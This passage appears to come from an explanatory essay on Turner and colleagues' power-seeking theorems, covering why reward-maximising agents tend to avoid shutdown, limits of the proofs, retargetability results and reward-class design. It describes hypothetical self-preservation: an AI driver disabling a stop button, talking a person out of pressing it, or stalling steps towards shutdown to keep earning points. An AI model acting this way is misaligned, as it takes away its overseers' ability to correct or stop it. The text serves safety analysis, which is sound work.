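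Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as the reward it could get from there by acting optimally, averaged over a range of possible reward functions. If each room's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the left room's reward averages 0.5, while the best of three rooms averages 0.75. The hall therefore gives the agent more power, meaning it can achieve more of the goals it might have.

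Being switched off is like going through the left door, because the agent then stays in one state forever. Turner and colleagues proved that agents maximising their long-run average reward will tend to avoid being switched off when other lasting states are available. In Pac-Man, for example, the best policy for most rewards, including those unrelated to the game's usual score, is to avoid being caught by the ghosts straight away.

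Suppose an AI system drives you to the airport and its only reward is 100 points for arrival, so the trip is worth about 74 points. If there is a 5% chance that you will press the stop button, the system gains about 3.7 points by disabling the button first, which gives it a reason to resist correction. Adding the other four of the original five features to the reward wouldn't remove this incentive, because none of them includes the button, an omission that seemed harmless.

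The theorems are narrower than this story suggests. They assume a finite world that the agent can see completely, an optimal policy, and environments with the right symmetries. They also give equal weight to every way of shuffling a reward, although developers don't choose rewards by shuffling them. Having more options isn't always better, either. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one path offers more power, but a different path is best for two thirds of goals. Having many options is also different from having power over people, and they say they don't yet formally understand when agents that seek options will also take that power.

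### It depends on what the reward can mention

The tendency to choose the right door depends on which rewards you count. Suppose the left door leads to three buttons that do nothing, and the agent must press one. If the reward can depend on which button it presses, there are now three possible histories behind each door. If the goal is one of these six histories, picked at random, the right door is best only half the time.

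The differences become extreme over a longer task. Suppose the agent presses a button ten times. The buttons behind the left door still do nothing, while each press behind the right door takes the agent to one of three rooms. The goal is again one possible outcome, picked at random.

| What the reward can depend on | Outcomes behind the left door | Outcomes behind the right door | Goals that favour the right door |
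|---|---|---|---|
| The final room | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| The sequence of rooms | 1 | 59,049 | More than 99.99% |
| The sequence of rooms and buttons | 59,049 | 59,049 | 50% |

Turner worked out this pattern in later writing on the theorems. When rewards can depend on every action and observation, there is no general tendency to seek power, and the best behaviour for a typical reward looks like random twitching. The tendency can be very strong when rewards depend only on what the agent observes, and falls in between when they depend on single states.

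This creates a problem for anyone who applies the simple-reward requirement. If the class of allowed rewards includes one for every possible sequence of actions, power-seeking is no more likely than anything else, but every deterministic policy passes the test. An obvious way to make the test rule out some policies is to allow only rewards for outcomes, but that brings back the tendency to seek power.

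One critic of the theorems objected that their results depend on what the state includes, which shouldn't matter. If a camera in the room records every button the agent presses, each sequence of presses leads to a different state. The tendency then formally disappears, even though the camera gives the agent no new reason to accept being switched off. Turner replied that it disappears only if you count rewards that depend on the recording. The rewards people actually want to give an agent are far more structured than that, so the tendency should survive in practice. The rewards in a readable class are structured in this way too.

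### Features, signs and short descriptions

Defining rewards as a weighted sum of features can weaken or remove the tendency to stay on. If the only feature is whether the agent is still running, a positive weight favours staying on and a negative weight favours shutting down. Rewards are then split equally between the two, even if there are a thousand ways to stay on. If each of those thousand outcomes had its own independent reward, nearly all reward functions would favour staying on.

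The signs of the weights can matter too. An agent that earns points for collecting resources in a strategy game has reasons to expand and defend itself. If it loses points for resources instead, it may build a few units, use up what it has and stop. But an agent whose goal is to have less can still benefit from gaining control first. In losing chess, where you win by getting rid of all your pieces, the early game can look much like ordinary chess because a dominant position lets you force your opponent to take your pieces.

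Turner showed that it can't be true in general that the simplest rewards are mostly harmless and only intricate ones make an agent want power. If a reward favours the left door, you can describe one that favours the right door by adding an instruction to swap two rooms. Suppose the instruction takes 10 bits and each extra bit halves a reward's probability. Then the rewards that favour the right door must together be at least 1/1,024 as probable as those that favour the left. This is a weak lower limit, and Turner expects the true ratio to be much higher.

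Even this limit may not apply if a developer writes a small class of rewards by hand, because the class may not include the swapped reward. If the only reward allowed is "1 for staying in the left room", policies that serve it have no tendency to take the right door. The theorems describe what happens when people choose goals without regard to these incentives, but a developer who picks a short list of rewards can check each one.

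### Do trained networks behave like this?

Real networks are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that agents are optimal and examines whether changing a setting, such as the numbers in an agent's reward, can redirect it. Suppose an agent chooses between two doors. If every setting that sends it through the left door has three distinct variants that send it through the right, then at least three times as many settings favour the right door. This can hold for agents that settle for a good enough outcome or make soft-optimal choices, and it holds even for an agent that always picks the worst outcome.

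The theorem applies only if the variants belong to the allowed class. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with rewards that add up the items an agent is carrying at the end of an episode of Montezuma's Revenge, which is close to the weighted sums a developer might use. Suppose the agent can get only a key in the first room and must leave to find a sword. If it stays because keys are worth more, swapping the two weights gives it a reason to leave. If the class allows points for keys but none for swords, the weights can't be swapped and the theorem doesn't apply.

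The agent also has to be competent enough to be redirected. An early deep-learning method called DQN couldn't get out of the first room, so no choice of weights would have made it leave. Better methods can explore the whole level, so changing their weights can change where the agent goes. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will be easier to redirect and so more likely to produce agents that seek power. A developer who builds a policy family with adjustable weights wants it to be easy to redirect, because that makes it useful.

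Turner later raised the more basic objection that rewards are not goals, and that a network trained on a reward may not try to get it in new situations. The 2022 paper mentions this objection in a footnote. Turner now considers some of the earlier writing on the theorems correct in its technical claims but practically irrelevant to alignment, because it treated rewards as the network's goals and assumed optimal policies.

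The objection has less force against policies that meet the simple-reward requirement. A developer accepts these policies only if they behave almost as if they were maximising a reward, so the requirement selects the kind of agent that the theorems describe, but only in the situations the developer tests. The network may have learned to drive well without any tendency to protect its ability to keep driving, and it may never have encountered a stop button.

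*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) tries to cover that case. It assumes that the network learns some goal consistent with the rewards it got in training, which need not be the training reward itself or the goal its developers had in mind. It proves that in a new situation where the network can either shut down or avoid shutting down, it is likely to avoid it. The theorem still requires the network to have a goal, so it doesn't apply to a network that is just a bundle of habits. Changing such a network so that it acts on one reward everywhere could make the theorem apply to it.

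Philosophers have also questioned how much follows from results like these. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines whether such results make it likely that AI will soon threaten humanity's survival. That would take much more than a preference for keeping options open. The agent would have to want a great deal of power, be able to get it, and find that the benefits of taking it from people outweighed the drawbacks. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) quotes Carlsmith's argument about incentives to seek power, which applies only "other things equal". Other things are not equal if, for example, the agent receives a large penalty for disabling a stop button.

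### Choosing a reward class

A developer can directly test a class of rewards that is small enough to read. Before accepting any reward in it, the developer can put a stop button into a simulated environment and calculate how much an agent would gain by disabling the button. The AI driver gains 3.7 points if there is a 5% chance that you will press it, and about 74 if you are certain to. A penalty of 100 points for disabling the button would be enough in every case, because the trip is never worth more than that. The calculation isn't this simple for a large learned reward.

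The choice of features also affects how much harm an omission can do. Rewarding goals rather than steps towards them is safest, and any step that has to be included should be rewarded only once. The developer should include anything that could become disastrously scarce, even if it rarely matters day to day. Where that isn't possible, something outside the agent's control can set a minimum, as the law did for the parks. This protection works even if the agent's reward is wrong.

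A discount factor of zero would remove the incentive to keep options open, but it would also stop the agent from planning. Penalties for particular kinds of interference leave it able to plan, but they can have gaps. A driver that loses 100 points for disabling the stop button could instead talk you out of pressing it, or take a road where stopping is dangerous. More features could close these gaps, but each one makes the reward harder for people to understand. Marklund and colleagues point out that rewarding an agent for each step towards being switched off can also go wrong, because the agent may keep taking such steps and never finish so that it can go on earning points.
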